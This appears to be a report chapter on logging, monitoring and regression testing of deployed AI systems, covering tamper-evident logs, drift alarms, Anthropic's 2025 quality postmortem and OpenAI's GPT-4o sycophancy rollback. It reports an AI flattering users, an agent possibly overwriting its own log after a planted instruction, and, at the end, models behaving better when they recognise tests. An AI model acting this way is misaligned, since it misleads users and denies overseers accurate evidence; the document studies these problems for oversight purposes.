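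CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* requires providers to decide how much detail to log based on the harm the system could do. If the harm is irreversible, they must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace it to its source, which might take much longer than six months. The draft also counts an expected change that fails to occur as an event, so a log could record that a required approval never arrived.

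For the purposes of Article 12, the draft treats a system as traceable if an authority or the provider can use its logs to check that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An investigator needs more than that, because the office assistant was running the right version for its intended purpose when it double-booked Ortiz.

### Storing and reviewing the logs

Storage is a small part of the cost of logging. Suppose an organisation's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day, with 50 steps per task and 4 kilobytes of text (roughly 600 words) per step. The log grows by 2 gigabytes (GB) a day and reaches about 366 GB after 183 days, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

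This sum is correct only if the log stores each piece of text once. Many agents resend the whole task history to the model at every step. A log that saved each full input would store 4 KB for step 1, 8 KB for step 2 and 200 KB for step 50. The total per task would rise from 200 KB to 5,100 KB, and the six-month total to about 9.3 terabytes. Storing that much is still affordable, though screenshots or audio would add much more.

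Reviewing the logs costs far more. If a person needs five minutes to read a trace, checking 1% of the tasks takes more than eight hours a day, and checking all of them would take over 100 full-time staff. Providers therefore automate much of the work. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that providers use quick filters during a conversation, slower checks on anything the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. People still have to judge the alerts, and more sensitive filters produce more of them.

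Automated review also misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A log should therefore let staff find the trace behind a complaint. OpenAI's feedback process, for example, lets users submit a conversation's identifier, which the company can match to its records.

### Protecting the people in the logs

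A complete log of the office assistant would contain a copy of every email, personnel record and invoice it had read, so someone who cannot open the personnel files might be able to read them in the log. The firm should restrict access to the log at least as tightly as access to the most sensitive material in it, and record who reads the log. The logging software should remove passwords and other credentials before saving a tool call. These problems are harder where the logs hold judges' confidential work or recordings of family life.

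Deleting logs sooner limits the damage from a leak but destroys evidence. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation becomes necessary. They also favour keeping logs longer in riskier settings, such as when an agent handles financial decisions or can make purchases. As of May 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. An organisation that needs six months of logs should therefore check its supplier's terms and keep its own copy if necessary.

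Pseudonyms offer some protection while preserving the sequence of events. The firm replaces each name with a code, such as "user 17", and stores the key elsewhere. But the logged text can still identify a person. If user 17 asks for leave on the date of a particular operation, colleagues may recognise them. Sidhu and colleagues warn that people can sometimes be re-identified even from pseudonymised or aggregated data. For incident reports that leave the organisation, Ezell and colleagues suggest redacted logs, with fuller versions available to investigators on request.

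Analysts can also study many conversations without reading them. Anthropic described a system for this, Clio, in 2024. A model extracts general features from each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. Clio then discards groups with too few users or conversations and checks the remaining summaries for private information. Analysts can see, for example, that many people are asking for help with tax forms, or that a set of accounts is producing spam.

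Aggregation hides rare events, including serious ones, because a harm to three people may never form a large enough group. It also hides the order of steps within a task. The invented calendar failure would probably fall into a large group about scheduling meetings, where it would look like a success. The model that writes the summaries can also make mistakes, and an analyst who sees only the summaries cannot easily catch them. Aggregate analysis helps show how people use a system, but explaining individual failures still requires traces.

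### When several companies hold the log

Often no single organisation has the whole trace. The office assistant's provider may log the model's inputs and outputs, while the firm records the approvals and the calendar company records what happened during the 30-second delay. The firm's log shows that the calendar timed out, but only the calendar company can find out why. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the unsolved problems in monitoring.

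A partial remedy is to give each task an identifier that every component records and passes on, so that investigators can join the logs later. The companies' clocks must also agree closely enough for investigators to put the events in order. Contracts need to settle who keeps which records and how quickly they must hand them over. Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about information and technical access, but it exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The Act's retention duties cover only logs under an organisation's control.

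Users hold some of the evidence. When an agent works in a browser, its log may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to share their settings and permissions, as many software companies do after a crash. A provider that runs the browser itself can keep these records without asking users.

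### Logs that someone can alter

A log is weak evidence if the people or systems under investigation can change it. An agent with permission to edit files might overwrite its own log by accident or because of a planted instruction. An administrator who granted a careless permission might want to delete the record of it. Separate software should therefore write the log to a place where the agent cannot edit or delete it. The program that checks tool calls is a good choice for this because every call passes through it, including those it blocks.

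Cryptography can make later changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The logging software calculates a fingerprint for each entry from the entry's text and the previous fingerprint:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here *H* is the hash function and *h*ₙ is the fingerprint of entry number *n*. If someone changed line 5 of the calendar trace to remove the timeout, the fingerprints of line 5 and every later line would no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the firm should regularly send the latest one to an outside party, who can later compare it with the log.

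This method conflicts with deletion, because removing one person's data breaks the chain. The firm can avoid this by storing the text separately, combining it with a random number, and putting only a fingerprint of the combination in the chain. It can then delete the text and the random number without breaking the chain, and nobody can practically recover the text by testing guesses against the fingerprint. An intact chain proves only that nobody has changed the entries since the outside party received the chain's fingerprint. It doesn't show that the entries were accurate when the software wrote them, or that the software recorded everything the agent did.

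## Detecting that a live system has got worse

A fault in conventional software often causes a crash or an error message, but an AI system can stay online and return well-formed answers while their quality falls. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) call this a silent failure in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*. A log of what the system did does not show whether it is doing worse than last month, so the operator has to keep measuring its live behaviour and comparing it with a baseline.

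### Setting up the monitoring

The operator should choose a measure based on the harm it wants to prevent. The small firm's office assistant could send a confidential file to the wrong person or pay an invoice twice, so the firm might measure the share of tasks that contain such serious errors. Response times and completed tasks are easier to measure, but both could look normal while the assistant sends out the wrong files. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe used the term "streetlight effect" for the habit of searching where data is plentiful. For an agent, the measure should also cover the steps in the trace, because an agent can reach a correct result through an unsafe action.

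To record a baseline, reviewers grade a random selection of ordinary tasks over several weeks, using written rules for what counts as a serious error. They also note which versions of the model and instructions were running. The rules have to stay the same, since stricter grading in June would look like a decline since March. The firm should also record separate figures for different kinds of task and user, because an average can stay level while one group's results get worse. After deliberately changing the system, the firm needs a new baseline, but it should keep the old one for comparison. Otherwise each new baseline could absorb a small decline, and the total decline could grow large without setting off an alarm.

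Once the baseline exists, reviewers continue to grade a random sample of live tasks. A sample of complaints would exaggerate the failure rate, and a sample of tasks that staff chose to show the reviewers would probably understate it. The firm can also run extra reviews of payments or other risky actions, as long as it reports those results separately.

The next decision is how bad a result must be to set off an alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between false alarms and delay. Suppose that reviewers grade 200 tasks a week and that 2% contained a serious error during the baseline period, an average of 4 a week. If the alarm goes off at 10 errors in a week, chance alone will trigger it about once every two and a half years. But if the true error rate doubles to 4%, the alarm will take three to four weeks on average to go off.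 Lowering the threshold to 8 errors cuts the delay to about two weeks but causes a false alarm roughly every 20 weeks. The firm can reduce both false alarms and delay by reviewing more tasks each week. It can also use a rule that adds up excess errors from week to week, so that a lasting increase sets off the alarm even if no single week looks bad.

Finally, somebody has to act on the alarm. Workshop participants complained that it was unclear what should happen after a monitor found an anomaly, and who had the power to respond. Naveed and colleagues found that existing methods largely automate observation and detection but leave much of the investigation and response to people. The firm should therefore name the person who receives the alarm and a deputy, set a time limit for a first look, and let that person suspend the assistant's outgoing messages without waiting for a meeting.

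### Changed inputs, worse results and late answers

Input drift is a change in what people send to a system. If the firm takes on several French clients, the share of French emails in the assistant's inbox might rise from 2% to 15%. A program can detect this by comparing last week's inputs with the baseline inputs, without checking whether the assistant handled any of them correctly. The drawback, as *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) points out, is that such a shift may not affect performance at all. In this example, the assistant may handle French emails just as well as the others.

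Performance can also decline while the inputs stay the same. A supplier may update the model, or the right answer may change. If a firm lowers the amount that staff can spend without a manager's signature, an assistant that still applies the old limit will make mistakes on some invoices it used to handle correctly. To catch this, a monitor has to count errors by checking the system's answers against correct ones.

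Those answers often arrive late. An auditor may find a duplicate payment months after the assistant made it. If errors take 90 days to find, this month's error rate describes the system as it was 90 days ago, possibly several versions back. Other answers never arrive. An employer that uses AI to sort applications eventually learns how the people it hired perform, but not how the rejected applicants would have performed. Similarly, courts can't observe what defendants they keep in jail would have done if released.

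Operators then use a proxy, a measure they expect to move with the one they cannot get. The firm might count how often staff rewrite the assistant's drafts, or use a second model to estimate which answers are wrong. Proxies can mislead, because staff may rewrite fewer drafts when the drafts have improved or when they are busier and have stopped reading them. Naveed and colleagues list checking proxies among the field's unfinished tasks. The firm can do a simple check itself by having people grade a few dozen of the same tasks each month and seeing whether their grades still agree with the proxy.

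### What a clean sample proves

Reviewers who find no failures may conclude that there are none, but a clean sample only limits how common failures can be. If a fraction *p* of all uses fail, the chance that *n* independent, randomly chosen uses contain no failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The largest failure rate reasonably compatible with a sample of *n* cases and no failures is the rate *p* that gives such a sample a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this 95% upper confidence bound the rule of three.

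After 3,000 clean reviews, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or one in a thousand, so a system could still fail up to 1,000 times in a million uses. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the sample is too small to show that. Reviewers would need 300,000 clean reviews to bring the bound down to 10 failures in a million uses. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than a dozen people working full-time for a year.

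The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 2,000 failures per million. The rule doesn't hold if the sample isn't random or the reviews aren't independent. Three thousand messages from 100 long conversations contain much less information than 3,000 messages from different people, since one conversation that goes wrong can produce dozens of related errors. A sample with no failures in May also gives no assurance about June if the provider updated the model in between.

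### Why most alarms about rare harms are false

Reviewers can read only a small share of conversations, so providers use automatic detectors to scan all of them. This is difficult because serious harm is rare. If 100 of a million conversations are harmful, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 90 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
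|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are right, fewer than one in a hundred. The detector wrongly flags just 1% of harmless conversations, but there are 9,999 of those for every harmful one. At five minutes per flag, it would take people about 840 hours to find the 90 real cases.

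The number of flags is also a poor guide to whether the system has got worse. If harmful conversations doubled to 200, the detector would raise about 10,178 flags, an increase of 89. The number of false flags can easily vary by 100 between batches of a million conversations by chance, so an operator who watched only the total would probably miss the increase in harmful conversations.

If a second, more careful check of the flagged conversations also catches 90% of harmful cases and wrongly passes on 1% of harmless ones, it leaves 81 real cases and about 100 false ones. Reviewers can read these 181 conversations in 15 hours, and would now notice if harm doubled. However, the two checks together miss 19 harmful conversations, instead of the 10 missed by the first check alone. The calculation also assumes that the checks make unrelated mistakes. If both are language models that react to the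 same alarming words, the second check will remove fewer of the false flags.

### Comparing the methods

An operator has at least five ways to check whether a live system has got worse, and each misses different problems. An automatic classifier is a program trained to sort outputs into categories, such as harmful and harmless. An AI judge is a language model that grades another system's outputs against written instructions.

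| Method | What it finds well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic classifiers | Familiar kinds of bad output, in every conversation | Many false flags when the harm is rare; unfamiliar harms get through |
| AI judges | Poor reasoning or missing information, across thousands of outputs | The judge can itself change |
| Human review | Subtle errors and problems that nobody expected | Cost limits it to small samples |
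| User complaints | Failures that no test covers | Many people never complain |
| Repeated fixed tests | Changes in the system, since the questions stay the same | Failures on tasks outside the test go unnoticed |

There is little evidence of how well these methods work in practice. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, of which 78 presented a monitoring method or tool. Of those 78, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine tested the monitoring in live use. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from outside the academic literature, much of it from companies that sell monitoring tools.

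AI judges can score a system's outputs faster than people can, but a judge usually runs on a model that its provider updates. If an update makes the judge stricter, the operator will see scores fall and blame the system being monitored. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having people grade a fixed set of items before monitoring starts, then having the judge regrade the same items at intervals. Because the items and human grades never change, a lasting shift in the judge's scores on those items must come from the judge. If live scores fall while scores on the fixed items hold steady, the cause lies in the system or its inputs.

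An AI judge can also supplement a small number of human grades. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a test on a small question-answering model. From a chosen moment, the experimenters gave the model questions it could not answer correctly. Adding AI-generated grades to the limited human ones significantly shortened the average time to the alarm, and more accurate grading models gave tighter estimates of the error rate. The experimenters staged this decline, so the method may work less well on the gradual, uneven declines that operators often face.

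Complaints take little effort for the operator to collect, but they come from an unrepresentative group. A participant in Rao and colleagues' study warned that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. The number of complaints is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often a system fails, though a sudden rise is worth investigating.

People find many of the failures that monitors miss. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) analysed incidents that Microsoft recorded between June 2020 and February 2024. Engineers, customers and other people reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. About 11.0% of the incidents that monitors reported in the AI services were false alarms, compared with 3.8% in the other services. Nearly half of the AI services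 were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service.

That 11.0% is far below the 99% in the worked example because most of these monitors track the overall rate of a common, easily recognised event rather than search for a rare conversation. One raised an alarm if more than 4% of a service's calls had failed over the past hour. Such monitors are useful where they apply. Microsoft's engineers resolved incidents raised by monitors faster than those reported by people, partly because the alerts often linked to a troubleshooting guide.

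The study covers one company and ends in early 2024, so the percentages may have changed. It is also mostly about services that were slow, unavailable or failed to start. Among the severe AI incidents that Chen and colleagues classified by symptom, only 14.5% involved invalid output, such as poor answers or a faulty content filter. The 38.3% therefore does not measure how often people, rather than monitors, discover harmful answers. It also excludes failures that neither noticed.

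### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail three faults that made its Claude models give worse answers to some users in August and early September 2025. The faults were in the infrastructure that runs the models. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for the same quality on all of them.

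The earliest was a routing fault. From 5 August, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that would accept much longer inputs. At first this affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more than others, because a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the original one.

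On 25 August, a configuration error on the servers with Google chips began to corrupt some outputs. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The error occasionally assigned high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so the answer to an English question might include a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious mistake. The error affected two models until 28 August and a third, Sonnet 4, until Anthropic rolled back the change on 2 September.

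In the same week, Anthropic released new code for choosing tokens on the Google chips. The code exposed a hidden bug in the compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip, which sometimes made the system drop the most likely token. A workaround from December 2024 had been masking the bug, and the engineers had removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug was hard to pin down because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic withdrew the code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users' reports suggested that Opus 3 had the same problem. It also withdrew the code for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it never reproduced the bug there. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log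 of the incident, the company declared the matter resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the routing fault began.

Anthropic's checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. The benchmarks missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A fault that misdirected 0.8% of requests would lower a test score by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if every misdirected request failed. On a test of 1,000 questions that a model normally gets 80% right, chance alone often moves the score by more than a point, which could hide a drop of that size.

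Users did notice, but their reports were confusing because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so many people had trouble while others saw nothing wrong. In early August, Anthropic could not tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine traffic change. Reasonable privacy rules also slowed the work, because they limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback.

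Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, adding a test for unexpected characters, and promising to run quality tests continuously on the live service. The live tests matter most for the routing fault, because a test that bypasses that service's routing cannot detect misrouted requests.

Claude Code's decline in March and April 2026 is a comparable case, and shows how easily faults can escape even improved checks. This time the problems were in the product built around the model, so testing the model alone would not have found them. One bug, which discarded Claude's earlier reasoning, reached users on 26 March and stayed until 10 April. According to Anthropic, it got past human and automated code review and several kinds of automated test, partly because it appeared only after a long idle period, and partly because an unrelated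 change to how the product displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. Once again, several faults reached different users at different times and together looked like a general decline. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact version the public gets.

### The monitoring plan in the AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk AI system to set up and document a monitoring system proportionate to the risks. The provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, to judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. The data may come from deployers or other sources, but the duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by law enforcement bodies that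 use the system.

The monitoring has to follow a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation that authorities can inspect. Article 72 itself does not specify a measure, a sample size, an alarm threshold or a time limit for responding to an alarm. The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding implementing act by 2 February 2026, with a template for the plan and a list of what every plan must include. The July 2026 amendment deleted that requirement, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027.

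Guidance is not binding, so providers will have more freedom to fit a plan to their own system, and authorities will have less basis for challenging an inadequate one. The duties for listed sensitive uses begin only three months after that deadline, so a provider that waits for the template could not record a baseline over several months beforehand and would have little time to arrange for deployers to supply data. Makers of medical devices and certain other regulated products may add the required elements to their existing monitoring plans if the level of protection is equivalent. Financial institutions have the same option for some of their high-risk systems.

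## Testing every update

Regression testing looks for a decline before an update reaches users, while monitoring finds it afterward. Testers run the old and new versions of a system on the same cases and compare the results. A regression is a case that worked before a change and fails after it. Tests of ordinary software usually check that the same input still gives the same output. An AI system's output varies between runs, and many different answers may be acceptable, so the comparison takes more work.

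*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends retesting an agent after any change to its prompt, knowledge base, tools or model. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of a particular task, is also a reason to test. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that it may change what a model refuses to do outside that task.

### Better on average, worse on some cases

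*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. The researchers asked each version whether 1,000 numbers were prime, and half of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt told the models to reason step by step. In March, GPT-4 did so, and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June, its answers averaged about four characters, and it almost always answered that the number was not prime, which was right half the time. The drop may therefore reflect a change in how GPT-4 followed instructions more than a loss of mathematical ability. In either case, a business that relied on the same prompt would have got more wrong answers after the update.

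Updates that improve a model overall also break some answers. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six updates to small open-weight models, which raised average accuracy by between 4 and 29 percentage points. In one question, a teacher has five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class paying $15 each. The older model, Qwen2.5, correctly gave the weekly income as $7,425. Its successor, Qwen3, answered $2,925, the total for 13 classes instead of 33. Sheng and Lu also looked for a warning sign, such as the new model's low confidence in its answer, that would predict which answers an update would break. No single sign worked best across all tasks and updates, so a deployer has to test the cases it cares about.

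*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how much change a small average gain can hide. The study put 2,000 exam questions to two pairs of small models, ten times each, and counted a question as changed only if its success rate moved by more than random variation would explain. Llama 3.1's average accuracy was 1.6 points higher than Llama 3's, but it did better on 11.0% of questions and worse on 10.3%. Qwen 3's average was 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but it did better on 15.3% of questions and worse on 12.7%. Qwen got worse at law and Llama at physics. The evidence of worsening is weaker for Qwen, because randomly swapping the version labels could have produced as many worsened questions as the study found.

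A small update does not necessarily break fewer answers. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more newly broken answers when the overall gain was smaller. Large upgrades can also weaken particular skills. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o was up to 50% worse than the older GPT-3.5-turbo at handling missing imports, the lines that load code a program depends on.

### Choosing the cases

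The first step is to collect test cases from essential tasks and past failures. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a small, fixed set of these cases automatically whenever the model, prompts, retrieval method or main documents change. For the small firm's office assistant, essential tasks would include paying each invoice only once and keeping personnel files inside the firm. Past failures would include the meeting it booked over Ortiz's client appointment.

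That failure is hard to recreate, because the calendar service now responds normally and the agent may take different steps. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that addresses this problem by recording every exchange between an agent and its model or tools. A tester can replay the recording up to a chosen point and run new code from there. For the office assistant, the tester would replay the calendar timeout, run the repaired software with a dummy email tool, and check that no invitation went out.

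Chawla and Koul tried the method on six small incidents. In one, an agent misread an order for about $1,000 of stock as an order for 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. In all six, the faulty code failed the tests and the repaired code passed. But Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together and simulated the model's responses, so the trial shows that the mechanism works but not how many real regressions it would catch. Each recording also covers only one input. When they made 192 small changes to the repaired code, no test built from these recordings could detect 110 of them.

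### Fixing the scoring rule

Testers should write the scoring rule before they see the new version's results, so that they are not tempted to excuse its failures. The rule can check whether the assistant paid the right amount or whether a confidential file left the firm, but it shouldn't require identical wording.

Refusals need a separate score. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) used a scale that put refusals in the least harmful category, so a model that refused everything would have received the safest possible score. The newer GPT and Claude models in that study refused less often than their predecessors, while the newer Qwen model refused more often. A change in the harmfulness score could therefore come from a change in how often the model refused.

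Each serious risk also needs its own pass mark. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that must pass at least 95% of its database tests, format every structured output correctly and commit no security violations. If an update misses any of these marks, the firm blocks it for review. With a single average score, better database code could make up for a security failure.

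Chishti and colleagues tried this approach by hand with 25 prompts and seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Authentication and database code stayed stable from model to model, while structured outputs changed more. A function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day but failed a security-related test the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced change by the provider, but they did too few runs to rule out ordinary variation.

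### Comparing the two versions

The next step is to run both versions on the same cases, with the same tools, permissions and scoring rule. Suppose a firm has 1,000 cases, of which the old version passes 920 and the new one 930.

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 880 | 40 | 920 |
| Old version fails | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

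The update repaired 50 cases and broke 40. Researchers divide the number of newly broken cases by different totals. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses all cases, which gives 40/1,000, or 4.0%. Sheng and Lu use only the cases that the old version passed, which gives 40/920, or 4.3%.

McNemar's test checks whether the overall gain could be due to chance. It leaves out the 910 cases with the same result under both versions and compares the repaired cases with the broken ones:

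(50 − 40)² / (50 + 40) = 100/90 ≈ 1.1

If the two versions were equally good, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The result of 1.1 is far below that conventional threshold, so the test does not establish that the new version is better. To exceed it with 90 changed cases, the firm would need at least 55 repairs against 35 new failures. The test also assumes the cases are independent, which would be wrong if, for example, one change in date format had broken 30 of them.

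Even a significant gain would not settle whether to release the update, because McNemar's test gives every case the same weight. Somebody has to read the 40 new failures. If 38 are clumsy calendar notes and two are personnel files sent to outsiders, the two leaks should block the release.

### Repeating the runs

Some of the 40 apparent regressions may be due to chance. If a case succeeds 90% of the time under both versions, there is a 9% chance that the old version passes and the new one fails. A hundred such cases would produce about nine apparent regressions and nine apparent repairs. The firm can estimate this noise by running the old version twice and comparing the results.

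Cacioli checked how well single runs detected changes after the Llama update. With the randomness switched off, comparing one run of each version missed 42% of the questions whose results had reliably changed. Of the questions it flagged, 25% had not reliably changed.

Single runs are even less useful for finding rare failures. If a failure occurs in 5% of runs, one run has a 5% chance of showing it, and five independent runs have a 23% chance. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

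1 − 0.95ⁿ

This first exceeds 95% at *n* = 59. Running all 1,000 cases 59 times would take 59,000 runs per version, so the firm would normally run that many repeats only for the few cases where a failure would be serious.

Measuring a change in the failure rate takes more runs than seeing one failure. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a 10-point fall in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the fall. That is about right for a fall from 90% to 80% if the tester already knows the old rate. If both rates are unknown, each version needs more than 200 runs. Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail, so that a team doesn't mistake too little evidence for a pass.

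The cost of testing an update depends heavily on the agent. Running 50 scenarios 100 times each takes 5,000 runs, which Bhardwaj prices at $25,000–75,000 for complex agents that cost $5–15 per run. But the 7,605 trials in Bhardwaj's own experiments cost $227, or about 3 cents each, and at that price 5,000 runs would cost about $150. Stopping tests as soon as the evidence was strong enough cut the number of trials in those experiments by 78%.

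### Releasing the update in stages

After an update passes its tests, the provider can release it to a small share of users, watch the results, and then expand the release or roll it back. If the provider chooses those users at random and keeps the rest on the old version, it can compare the two groups fairly, because the same news, holidays and outages affect both. The monitoring system's live alarms can run separately on each group.

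The main benefit of releasing an update in stages is that it limits the damage if the update is faulty. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, and an update raises serious errors from 1 to 3 per 1,000 conversations. A full release would cause 2,000 extra errors a day, while a release to 1% of users would cause about 20. The provider should decide in advance how long each stage will last and which results will stop the release, and it should keep the old version ready to run.

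A firm with 20 employees is too small to test an update on 1% of its staff, but it can run the new version on copies of real tasks, without letting it send or change anything, and then give it to two people for two weeks. The trial on copies shows what the assistant would have done, but not how staff would have responded. Both stages may be too short to reveal a harm that develops over months.

### OpenAI's sycophancy update

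The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users had passed through several of these steps. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. For each one, it trained the model on examples of good responses and then used reinforcement learning, which makes responses that score highly on reward signals more likely. Staff tested many small adjustments separately before combining them into one version.

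The April version combined several changes, including to how it used feedback, memory and more recent data. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new reward signal based on them probably encouraged flattery. Memory also made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. In its first account, on 29 April, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

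OpenAI ran automated evaluations of the combined version's skills, such as mathematics and coding, had experts talk to the model, ran safety tests, and gave the model to a small group of users while others kept the old one. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. It used tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress. OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but no release test measured it.

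OpenAI released the update despite expert testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Some testers were concerned about the model's tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time. Vague doubts are hard to act on because testers may have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. OpenAI could have measured sycophancy by testing the model on cases where the right answer was to disagree with the user.

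OpenAI released the update to everyone over two days, then monitored usage and feedback for two more. The small user trial was therefore its only chance to stop the update before it reached everyone. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery quickly. The full rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

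OpenAI then promised several changes to its release process besides the new sycophancy tests:

- Staff must explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. Problems with deception, reliability or personality can block it, even if the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good.
- Expert testers' impressions carry more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
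- The company announces even subtle updates and lists their known limitations. It had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the effects to be small.

The first change addresses the April mistake most directly, but it will work only if managers are willing to delay a release over a problem they cannot yet measure.

### When the provider retires a model

A deployer that rents access to a model has to switch to another by the date the provider shuts the first one down, even if the replacement fails the deployer's tests. After that date, the deployer cannot roll back to the old model or use a remedy that Sheng and Lu tested, which sends the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. The remedy had mixed results because it also discards correct answers from the new model. Only one of the three examples they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points.

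A newer model may also be less safe than the one it replaces. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 agent scenarios. On the main safety measure, the newer models did better in five families and worse in four, although some of the changes may be noise.

A deployer should start testing the replacement model as soon as the provider announces a shutdown. It should also run the old model several times on every test case and save the results, because nobody outside the provider will be able to run that model after the shutdown. If the replacement fails an important test, the deployer can rewrite its instructions, restrict its access, try another supplier or return that task to people. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep using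 its copy, but it then has to maintain the model itself.

### Tests that go out of date

A frozen test set makes versions comparable, but the work it represents keeps changing. When the firm lowers the amount that staff can spend without a manager's signature, a test with the old limit will fail a version that correctly applies the new one. A test set from before the firm took on French clients will contain no French emails. Recorded agent runs also become outdated as the agent changes. Chawla and Koul's software stops with an error if the agent makes more or fewer calls to a recorded tool than it did originally, so the team knows to make a new recording. It doesn't detect when the same calls happen in a different order.

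Repeated use also weakens a test set. If developers keep adjusting the instructions until every case passes, the score will rise faster than performance on new tasks. Publishing the cases creates a similar problem, because a later model may train on them. The firm can keep a fixed core for comparison, add recent tasks regularly and hold some cases back from the developers. Whenever it corrects or adds a case, it should rerun both versions of the system on the revised set, since scores from different test sets are not comparable.

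### Models that recognise tests

A model may notice signs that a task is a test, such as invented names, unusually tidy files or a familiar benchmark question. This matters if the model then behaves better, a suspicion that Rao and colleagues report. Regression testing is especially vulnerable because an update can change how often a model recognises tests.

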